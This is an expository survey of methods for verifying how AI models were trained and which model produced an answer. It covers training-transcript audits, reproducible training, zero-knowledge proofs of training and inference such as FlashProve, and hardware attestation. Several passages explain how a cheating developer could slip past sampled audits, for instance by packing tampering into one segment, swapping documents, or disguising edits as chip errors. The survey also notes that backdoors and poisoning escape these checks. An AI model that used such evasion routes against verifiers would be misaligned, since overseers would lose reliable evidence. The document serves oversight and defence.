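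### What an audit costs and what it catches

Choi and colleagues say that their methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. For each segment, the verifier computes losses on a sample of the segment's own documents twice, at the checkpoints before and after it, and once each on a sample of other training documents and a sample of validation documents. Each of these four sets is 1% of the segment's size, and computing a loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%.

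This leaves out retraining, the only part that directly exposes extra data. Retraining 4 of GPT-2's 18 segments takes another 4/18, or 22%, of the original run's compute.

If the verifier chooses its segments at random, the chance of picking at least one bad one follows from a standard formula, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, apply to training audits. With *N* segments, of which *k* are bad and *s* get retrained:

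```
P(caught) = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)
```

If the verifier picks 4 of 18 segments at random to retrain, there are 3,060 possible choices. If the developer tampered with 9 segments, 126 of these choices miss all 9, so the verifier catches the tampering about 96% of the time. If the developer tampered with only 1 segment, the verifier catches it about 22% of the time and would have to retrain 17 of the 18 segments to get above 90%. These figures assume that retraining a tampered segment always exposes the tampering.

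Saving checkpoints more often helps somewhat. If GPT-2's developer had saved one every 100 steps, there would be 180 segments, and tampering that filled one of the original segments would fill 10 of these shorter ones. A verifier that retrained 40 of the 180, using the same 22% of the training compute, would catch it about 92% of the time. But a developer could fit all its tampering into one short segment, which would bring the chance back down to 22%. More checkpoints also take more storage, and 180 copies of Llama 4 Maverick's weights would fill 144 terabytes.

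The verifier can improve on choosing segments at random by first plotting how far the weights moved in each one. If the developer added a lot of data to a few segments, those segments stand out, and the verifier can retrain them first. If it added data to every segment, the whole plot shifts upwards and none stands out, but any segment chosen at random will contain added data. A developer that adds a modest amount of data to a few segments may escape both checks, as Choi and colleagues admit. It could also add undeclared documents and skip the same number of declared ones, which removes the spike in the plot, although the bound on omitted data may reveal the swap.

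Xia and colleagues measured how much this kind of guidance helps in audits of outsourced fine-tuning, in which a client pays a provider to adapt an existing model. Their auditor draws part of its sample from steps with unusual losses or update sizes and the rest from all steps. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the unusual group contained 9 of the 15 steps in which the provider had used the wrong learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update), but only 1 of the 15 steps it had skipped. In full audits of a smaller model, guided sampling cut the time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate tampering, but took 38% longer than random sampling when skipped updates looked normal. The savings are optimistic because Xia and colleagues decided how many steps to check using their knowledge of where the tampering was, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

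The developer also mustn't learn which segments the verifier will choose until it can no longer change the record. Xia and colleagues have the provider commit to a hash of every step before anyone draws the sample. *OVIG* (2026) likewise requires the provider to post a Merkle root of its checkpoints before sampling.

### What the protocol misses

A developer could hide a whole coding test in one segment. If each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified took 2,000 tokens, including its solution, the set would total a million tokens, or 0.2% of one of GPT-2's segments. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was about 3%. They say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also can't detect small direct edits to the weights. A developer might be able to hide a spike by temporarily using a lower learning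 rate than it reports.

The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning either, where the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. These data don't exist when training starts, so the developer can't derive a seed from them. This is a large gap, because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of a model's skill at coding and reasoning. A developer that receives its data in large batches can still use the protocol, with a new seed for each batch. Checking a transcript also can't reveal a training run that the developer never declared.

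Finally, the verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the code as well as the data and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the check on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a similar arrangement between states and calls the need for code access a major downside, since governments may come to guard this information as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

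### Repeating a run exactly

Small additions to the training data escape detection mainly because the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences. A computer that keeps only three digits can get two answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding the other 0.4 changes nothing. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different models of chip split them differently, so their results differ slightly, and the differences grow over a training run.

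If two machines could repeat a run exactly, the verifier wouldn't need a tolerance, and one undeclared document would be enough to change the hash of the next checkpoint. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved exact repetition across three types of NVIDIA chip. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds them off after each layer, which removes most of the differences between chips. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that one chip would round it up and another down, the trainer logs which way it rounded and the auditor copies that choice. With GPT-2, the auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

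The method is "optimistic" because it assumes the trainer was honest until a client complains. An auditor then repeats the entire run and builds a Merkle tree from its own checkpoints. If its root differs from the trainer's, a binary search finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree, and a judge only has to examine the stretch of training leading to that checkpoint. This removes the margin of error but brings back the need to repeat the full run whenever a client complains.

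*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the referee's work much further. A client hires two or more providers to do the same training and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee compares their hashes to find the first step where they diverge, and then the first operation within it where they diverge, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee recomputes only that operation. The client is guaranteed the right result if at least one provider is honest, but it pays for the training at least twice. If all the providers collude, they can agree on a false result.

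Verde needs exact repetition too, and Arun and colleagues get it by making every chip add numbers in the same order. This made training a model with 1 billion weights about 60% slower on one type of chip. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to train a model with 1.61 billion weights from start to finish, on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 steps. They published all the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and software that lets anyone repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result.

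Donaghy and colleagues want volunteers to check individual steps until they have covered the whole run. Somebody would then eventually repeat any step that contained a hidden backdoor, which sampling could miss. This would take a lot of volunteers, because a typical step took 28 seconds on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips, and a volunteer with one H100 would need about 22 minutes at the same efficiency. The data are public, so anyone can also search them for a coding test. A company that wants to keep its data secret can't use this method.

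### Checking during the run

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move most of the checking to the developer's own machines. After every update, their software computes a fingerprint of the weights and adds it to a signed chain, along with hashes of the data. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check whether the declared data lead from one fingerprint to the next. The developer receives a certificate that a verifier can check without repeating the training. The verifier can also ask whether the run used a particular passage.

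Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training a 2-billion-weight model split across two chips took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. They report that their system reliably caught data additions that the memorization test of Choi and colleagues missed. That comparison is a little unfair, since Choi and colleagues never expected the memorization test to detect additions and used retraining for that instead. At the 1% sampling rate, the chance of catching at least one of *k* bad updates is 1 − 0.99^*k*, or about 95% for 300 bad updates but only 1% for a single one. Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly over the run, but a backdoor confined to a few updates would probably go undetected.

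Liu and Sharma's system reduces how much the verifier has to see, but the verifier has to trust a small program that runs on the developer's machines and signs the records. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. A developer who could do either could sign a certificate for a run that never took place. Their security proofs avoid this assumption by using a zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly, but the working system uses the scrambled program because it is faster.

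## Proving training without revealing the data or the weights

To check a training transcript, a verifier has to see the data and weights or trust a program on the developer's machines. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer proves that its committed data produced its committed weights, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or weights or trusting such a program.

Such a proof would also show that the developer has declared all the training data, which is the hard part of verifying an exclusion claim. Suppose a developer proves every update in a run, from the random starting weights to the finished model, and proves that each update used only items from the committed collection. Then no undeclared file could have changed the weights during the run. If the developer also proves that a coding test is absent from the collection, a tester knows that the run didn't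 use that copy of the test. A proof of every step would rule out even a small addition to the data, which an auditor could miss by retraining only a few segments. The obstacle is the amount of computation such a proof requires.

### Proving one step

Training repeats the same kind of step thousands or millions of times. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. In the backward pass, the computer works out the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. In the update, it moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Take a model with a single weight of 2, which makes predictions by multiplying its input by that weight. The input is 3, the right answer is 7, and the error measure is the squared difference:

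```
forward pass     prediction = 2 × 3 = 6
backward pass    gradient   = 2 × (6 − 7) × 3 = −6
update           new weight = 2 − 0.01 × (−6) = 2.06
```

The 0.01 is the learning rate. The developer has to prove that all three lines are correct, that 3 and 7 come from the committed data, and that the previous step ended with a weight of 2. The next step has to start from 2.06. A language model does billions of calculations like these in every step.

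Most proof systems can't handle a number like 2.06 directly. They use a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 up to some large prime, in which results wrap around like hours on a clock. A finite field has exact addition and multiplication but no rounding. The developer therefore converts the model to fixed-point numbers, for instance by multiplying everything by 1,000, so that 2.06 becomes 2,060. The product of two such numbers is 1,000 times too large, so the developer must divide it by 1,000, round the result, and prove that the rounding is correct. For functions that are awkward to build from addition and multiplication, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input and output appear together in a public table.

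Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give four reasons why proving a computation takes so much longer than doing it:

- AI chips are designed for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits.
- The proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes. The weights themselves would fit in 14 gigabytes.
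- The prover has to commit to all of these values.
- The values often don't fit in a chip's memory. One step of a 13-billion-weight model was too big for a chip with 40 gigabytes, and took 327 seconds to prove on one with 80.

All this is for a single step, and OPEN-1B, a fairly small language model, took 80,957 of them.

### ZKAudit

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, introduced ZKAudit, a system that proves the training of small image classifiers and recommender systems. The training half works like this:

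1. The developer commits to each item of training data, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. It uses public random numbers to decide the order in which the run will use the items.
3. It trains on one batch at a time in this order, and proves the forward pass, backward pass and update for each batch. If it leaves some layers of the model unchanged, it only has to prove the forward pass for those.
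4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The run can start from random weights or from a public model. Fixing the order in advance matters because a developer that controlled it could make the model behave differently on particular inputs without anyone being able to tell. If there is no trusted source of random numbers, the developer can derive the order from the Merkle root of the data, much as Choi and colleagues derive their seed. (In the other half of ZKAudit, the developer runs audit functions on the committed data and weights and proves the results.)

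Rounding turned out to be very important. Earlier systems, which only proved forward passes, rounded every division down. That does more damage in training because individual updates are so small. Suppose that the gradient is 0.06 and the learning rate is 0.01, so the weight should change by 0.0006. With a scale of 1,000, the smallest possible change is 0.001. Rounding down gives zero, and the weight never moves. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.001, which is at least a step in the right direction. To prove that *b* is *a* divided by *c*, rounded to the nearest whole number, ZKAudit's prover supplies a remainder *r* such that:

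```
2a + c = 2c × b + r,   where 0 ≤ r < 2c
```

In this example, *a* is 10 × 60 = 600 and *c* is 1,000. The left side is 2,200, so *b* = 1 and *r* = 200. Any other value of *b* would put *r* outside its range. For one small image classifier, proper rounding raised accuracy on a standard test from 59.1% to 70.4%.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues had similar trouble with softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. With a scale of 1,000, dividing straight away rounds probabilities of one third and two thirds to 0 and 0.001. The team multiplies by the scale a second time before dividing, which gives 0.333 and 0.667.

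Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds for MobileNet v2, a classifier with about 3.5 million weights. The time roughly doubled with each extra binary digit of precision. Proving a step for a small recommender system took 3 to 24 seconds. Each proof for the image classifier is only about 9 kilobytes and takes 10 milliseconds to verify.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues advertise costs as low as $10 for auditing a recommender and $108 for an image classifier. These figures cover audits run on a finished model, such as a search for images similar to a copyright holder's, but not the proof of training. That proof costs at least $282 for an image classifier that comes within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary training. At the $1.286 an hour they assumed for a cloud machine, $282 covers about nine days of computing. For the recommender, an audit that required two proved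 training runs cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the training in full but estimated the cost of all the proofs.

The ZKAudit paper describes two major limitations. First, ZKAudit can't detect data poisoning, because a proof that the developer trained on poisoned data would still be valid. Second, the proof reveals the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers), which many developers also treat as a trade secret. A verifier also needs separate evidence that the developer prepared the data correctly before committing to them.

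### Fine-tuning large models

Kaizen, another system from 2024, proves complete training steps for a 10.1-million-weight version of the image classifier VGG-11. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives Kaizen's proving time as 882 seconds per step. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 run in Choi and colleagues' experiments, would take about six months, and GPT-2 has 12 times as many weights as the VGG-11 version.

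Researchers have extended these proofs to much larger models by proving less of the training. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each chosen layer. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights has about 16.8 million of them. A typical add-on has only 65,536, in two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. The prover still has to account for the forward pass through the whole model, but only has to prove updates to the add-on.

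VeriLoRA uses this method on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take one chip 29 days. Xia and colleagues also ran VeriLoRA themselves, using inputs of 64 to 2,048 tokens. For a 7-billion-weight model, proving that the committed frozen weights had been used took about 11.5 seconds at every input length, while the equivalent work for intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Long training texts are therefore a bigger problem than the frozen weights. Checking a VeriLoRA proof also took 14–31% as long as producing it, so verification time isn't always negligible.

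The Verifiable Fine-Tuning system of Akgül and colleagues covers a whole LoRA run. The developer commits to the data, the starting model and a list of rules for the run, then proves each step and combines the proofs into one. The rules can include quotas, such as a maximum number of medical examples in each pass through the data. The developer can let the verifier recompute which examples went into each batch, or keep the selection secret and prove only that the examples came from the committed data. Keeping the selection secret adds about 6% to the proving time.

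With 2,048-token inputs, each step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the add-on. Four chips could combine 10,000 step proofs in under nine minutes. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could verify it in less than a fifth of a second. When Akgül and colleagues secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed. The fixed-point arithmetic raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2–3%.

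These are the best results so far for a complete fine-tuning run, but they are hard to judge because Akgül and colleagues don't report which model they fine-tuned or how big it was. Their proof accepts any update within a small margin of the correct one, to allow for approximations in the arithmetic. Others have exploited a similar margin to forge proof-of-learning records. Akgül and colleagues report that attempts to exploit theirs failed, and the much tighter margin probably helps, but small permitted errors could still add up over thousands of steps.

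A proof of fine-tuning also doesn't cover how the developer made the starting model. If the original training data included SWE-bench Verified, the developer could fine-tune the model on uncontaminated data, prove every step, and still have a model that has memorized the answers.

### Proving the score instead of the training

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids most of these costs by leaving out the training. It is called a "proof of training", but it proves how well a committed model scores on text that an auditor chooses, and not which data made the model. The audit has four steps:

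1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts each next token, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the text.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and proves the result.

The auditor chooses the text after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't train on that text to get a better score. The auditor still has to choose new text, since any passage that was on the web during the model's training may be in its training data.

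The proof covers one forward pass and no backward passes or updates, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. They calculated these times by measuring the main operations separately, using made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and adding up the results for each model, so a complete proof might take longer.

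This kind of proof is useful for a claim about what training achieved. If a company says it has adapted a model to biomedical text, an auditor can test the model on new biomedical papers without receiving the weights. But a developer that trained on pirated books would pass just as easily as one that bought them. An auditor could test the model on a passage from one of those books, because a model often predicts memorized text unusually well. The developer would then have to prove the model's true score on that passage. The score would only be a clue, however, since a model may also predict a passage well because it was trained on many similar ones.

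### A design for frontier models

The gap between these systems and the largest training runs is enormous. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a large run in zero knowledge would increase its cost about 500,000-fold, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could reduce the extra cost of training to between 2% and 10%. They have not built it. It would work as follows:

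1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed description of the training procedure, including the model's architecture.
2. The auditor picks some items from the dataset at random. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. During training, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes.
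4. Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable, record hashes of the data that pass between the developer's machines.
5. The auditor seals a stretch of this record with a signature, and only then chooses which steps and values to check.
6. The developer reloads the weights for a chosen step, repeats the calculation on its own chips, and proves in zero knowledge that the results match both the published hashes and the tap's record.

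Without the taps, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened, while its machines did something else. An auditor can install its own taps or, less securely, rely on network cards that sign the traffic they handle. Neither method would capture traffic between chips inside the same machine.

The architecture stays secret, which removes one of ZKAudit's two limitations. The auditor learns only the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The developer also doesn't have to convert the model to fixed-point numbers. The proof splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and checks that the chip followed the standard rounding rules. The proof works only if the developer can reproduce a step's results to the last digit.

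#### Where the savings come from

Most of the savings come from proving only a sample of the calculations. When an auditor checks the multiplication of two large tables of numbers, the developer proves only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰. Sampling makes a proof of one full step about 82,000 times smaller. Even so, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one step would take 1,024 chips seven hours and cost about $14,000 for a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Proving all 100,000 steps of their example run this way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training itself.

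They therefore expect the auditor to choose only ten full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks, which would together cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget. Like any audit by sampling, this design gives less certainty than proving every step, and small additions are hard to find. If a developer secretly trains on twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks of the training inputs have a 99% chance of exposing it. For 10% more data, the auditor needs 49 checks for the same chance. If the undeclared data are all in one step out of 100,000, then 1,000 checks of different steps have at best a 1% chance of finding them. The design is therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit on the size of a training run than to showing that a coding test wasn't in the data.

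#### How solid the estimates are

Making the training exactly repeatable accounts for the largest part of the 2–10% overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this part at 1.6–8.2% on a model with 7 billion weights running on eight chips, then extrapolated it to a model almost 60 times larger. They estimated, rather than measured, most of the remaining overhead. Developers of very large models also tend to split individual layers across several chips. With existing software, making the communication between those chips repeatable cuts its speed by 64–89%. The 2–10% figure excludes this slowdown because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software to solve the problem.

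Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for chips designed for verification. Researchers would first have to solve 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has done this, even for a model with a million weights, and they acknowledge that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Someone also has to build a trustworthy tap that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and work out how the traffic it records corresponds to the numbers in the model. Chips also make occasional errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, and a cheating developer might disguise its changes as such errors.

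Even if all this works, the design covers only the pre-training of dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. Many of the largest models now use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses roughly 32 billion for each token. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that later versions could add all of these, and that pre-training is the right place to start because every fine-tuned model depends on it. That order is reasonable, but a proof of concept finished 36 months from June 2026, in mid-2029, would still leave out much of what developers do today.

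### Relying on hardware

A developer can avoid proving the arithmetic if the verifier trusts the machine that did it. AICert, a demonstration by Aguirre and Millet, takes this approach and is built around a Trusted Platform Module. The module's record of the software, the data and the resulting weights becomes a signed "bill of materials" for the model.

This works with ordinary graphics chips and training code, and it doesn't need a separate proof for each step. But the verifier has to trust more than the security module and its maker. AICert uses a virtual module, which is software that the cloud company provides, so the verifier has to trust that company too. The verifier also has to trust the training software. A hash shows which program ran, but somebody still has to read the program to check that it doesn't load extra data.

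Trusted hardware has a record of security failures, and rival states would find it especially hard to trust the manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make the chips, and that an international agreement can't depend on any one company's supply chain.

AICert is also at an early stage. The 2024 version handled only fine-tuning, ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and required data that were publicly available online, so it couldn't help a developer with a secret dataset. No third party had audited it, nobody had tested how well it resisted attack, and it couldn't detect poisoned data.

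Developers can also combine hardware with zero-knowledge proofs. Akgül and colleagues ran the part of their system that chooses training examples inside a trusted execution environment, which attested that nobody had altered the program, while the zero-knowledge proof covered the arithmetic. This added 3–6% to the running time.

### The methods compared

All the zero-knowledge methods assume that the underlying cryptography is secure. The table lists what else a verifier has to assume or leave unproved.

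| Method | Largest model | What is proved | What is assumed or left open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million weights | Every training step used the committed data | Nobody poisoned the data; the architecture is public | Up to 328 seconds per image; at least $282 per run (estimate) |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | Complete training steps | The committed data are what the developer says they are | 882 seconds per step |
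| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | Single fine-tuning steps | How the developer made the starting model | 122–249 seconds per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not reported | A whole fine-tuning run, including quotas on the data | How the developer made the starting model; small numerical errors are harmless | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | A committed model's score on an auditor's text | Everything about the training data | 41–131 seconds per 512 tokens for models of 1.1 billion weights or more (sum of separate measurements) |
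| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Not built; planned for 405 billion | Randomly chosen parts of a pre-training run | The taps are honest; cheating is widespread enough for sampling to find | 2–10% of the training budget (estimate) |
| AICert | Not reported | Which code and data went into a fine-tuning run, signed by hardware | The security module, the cloud company and the training software are trustworthy | Not reported |

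## Proving cryptographically which model gave an answer

A proof of training ends with a commitment to a set of weights, but a customer also needs evidence that a remote server used those weights to answer a question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve proves that a particular set of committed weights gave a particular answer.

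Such proofs could expose a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, or one that uses a more expensive model to raise a test score. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, mentions another use, which is to verify a software developer's claim that an advanced cybersecurity model has checked its code for vulnerabilities. Customers currently can't tell whether such a claim is true.

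### How FlashProve works

Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, using a public version that stores each weight in four bits. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives most of the figures below. The work has three stages:

1. Commit. The provider computes a commitment to all the weights and publishes it. This takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment is good for roughly 16 million requests. Each customer downloads 6.5 megabytes of it, once.
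2. Prove. After the model has answered, the provider runs the prompt and answer through a prover program, which produces the proof. One NVIDIA H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof takes up 18.78 megabytes, which is several thousand times as much as the text.
3. Check. The customer runs a verifier program on an ordinary processor, without a graphics chip and without the weights. This takes about 17 seconds.

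The 17-second figure is for a processor running 24 threads (streams of work) at once. A single thread takes only 21 seconds, so an auditor with many proofs to check would finish sooner by giving each thread its own proof, if the machine has enough memory.

The prover can work quickly partly because the answer already exists. A language model normally writes one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. Once the whole text is known, a chip can process all its tokens in parallel, as it does with a prompt. FlashProve also proves several requests in one batch.

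### The sumcheck protocol

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Xia and colleagues say that most provers for large models therefore rely on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum without adding it up.

Suppose that a prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that their total is 17. It first writes them as a formula with two variables, which gives the four numbers when each variable is 0 or 1:

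```
g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

g(0, 0) = 3     g(0, 1) = 5     g(1, 0) = 2     g(1, 1) = 7
```

The check then goes as follows:

```
Round 1   prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1), and sends     8 + x
          verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1:                8 + 9 = 17, as claimed
          verifier picks a random x, say 4:              8 + 4 = 12

Round 2   prover sends g(4, y), which is                 −1 + 14y
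          verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1:                −1 + 13 = 12, as it should be
          verifier picks a random y, say 6:              −1 + 84 = 83

End       verifier checks the formula at (4, 6):         3 − 4 + 12 + 72 = 83
```

Suppose the prover claims a total of 18. The true line, 8 + x, would expose the false total at once, so the prover has to send a false line, such as 8 + 2x, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 8 + 10 = 18. When the verifier picks x = 4, the false line gives 16 instead of 12. The prover then has to defend 16 in the second round, for instance with the line 1 + 14y. At y = 6 this line gives 85, but the formula gives 83, so the verifier rejects the claim.

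Two different lines cross at one point at most, so a false line passes only if the verifier happens to pick that point. If the verifier chooses among a trillion values, a cheating prover's chance of success over both rounds is at most two in a trillion. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds and a sum of a billion takes about 30. In a matrix multiplication, each term is the product of two numbers, so the prover sends a parabola instead of a line. Two different parabolas can cross twice, but this adds little risk when the verifier has so many values to choose from.

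The last step connects the sum to the committed weights. A customer doesn't have the four numbers and so can't compute the formula's value at (4, 6). The prover supplies the value and proves that it agrees with the commitment. A provider that had used another model's weights would fail this check. To cover a whole network, the prover links many sumchecks, starting from the answer and working back through the layers to the prompt. In a zero-knowledge version, the prover also has to mask its messages with random numbers, because a line like 8 + x reveals something about the numbers used to compute it.

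### Proving only the experts in use

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router chooses among many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. It uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that FlashProve's prover has to account only for calculations that took place, so its work grows with the 17 billion weights used. If every token used all 400 billion, the prover would have more than 23 times as much multiplication to prove.

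The proof still has to cover the router's choices, because otherwise a provider could send every token to whichever experts it liked. The commitment also has to include all the experts, since the router might choose any of them.

At four bits each, 400 billion weights take up about 200 gigabytes, but an H100 holds only 80. The prover therefore keeps the weights in the machine's main memory and loads them onto the chip one layer at a time. This requires about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

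### What a proof costs

Anthropic compared the prover with vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times as much when vLLM was handling its heaviest load.

These figures depend on how well vLLM was performing. If the prover handles 111 tokens per second and is 72 times slower, each chip running vLLM must have been processing about 8,000 tokens per second. Large AI companies write their own serving software and have a strong incentive to make it faster than that. If a company served Maverick twice as efficiently, the ratio would be between 144 and 188, even though the proofs would take no more computation. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing the computation needed for proving with what a particular provider uses to serve the model, but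 it isn't a fixed property of FlashProve.

At 111 tokens per second, proving a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds on one H100. At $3 an hour for the chip, each proof costs a little under a cent. An auditor could easily afford a thousand such proofs, but a company with a billion users would more likely prove a sample of its answers than all of them.

Customers would also have to wait. The rate of 111 tokens per second is for batches of 24 requests, and each batch takes nearly four minutes. A request processed alone takes about one minute, at 17 tokens per second. Razzaq notes that batches of 64 reach 123 tokens per second but are unreliable on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, so larger batches would add little speed. With these delays, a customer would usually read an answer before finding out whether the right model had written it.

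The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. That is enough for a short question and answer, but a model fixing a bug may have to read many long files. According to Сизов, neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve yet, and Anthropic describes the work as intermediate progress.

### Other provers

FlashProve is still much faster than earlier methods. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number.

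Researchers have mostly worked with much smaller models. zkLLM, from 2024, handles models with up to 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues report that for the largest, it takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens, and the proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes. Proving one forward pass is enough to show how a model read a prompt, or which token it would write next. A provider that used a separate proof for each new token of a long answer would have to prove most of the same calculations repeatedly.

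In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) avoid this by proving a finished answer as a whole. Their system handles 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small version of Google's Gemma 3, and verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. They reached 1,855 tokens per minute by dividing the work among several machines. They also argue that zkLLM proves only certain components of inference, such as softmax, while Xia and colleagues count it as a proof of a full forward pass. This disagreement matters to customers because a provider could cheat in any component that the proof leaves out.

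FlashProve also has at least one close competitor. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system called Attestable, whose maker reports 53 tokens per second for a single request to a version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights. That is about three times FlashProve's speed for one request, although the figure comes from the company's own blog.

| System | Largest model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
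|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | One A100 chip |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 1.4 | One server without a graphics chip |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | One H100 chip |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, with 17 billion in use per token | 17 for one request; 111 for 24 | One H100 chip |

Xia and colleagues caution against ranking such systems by their reported overhead, because the systems run on different hardware, use different number formats and are designed for different levels of security.

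### Checking a few random paths

A provider can make its proofs far cheaper if the customer accepts a weaker guarantee. In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, proposed checking only a tiny part of each computation. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer before by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The protocol works like this:

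1. The provider answers the question and commits to the value of every neuron with a Merkle tree.
2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer.
3. The provider reveals that neuron's value, the values that fed into it and the weights that connect them, and shows that all of these match its commitments.
4. The verifier repeats the calculation. If the incoming values are 2 and 1 and the weights are 3 and −1, for example, the total should be 5.
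5. The verifier picks one of the neurons that fed into this one and checks it in the same way, continuing back to the customer's question.

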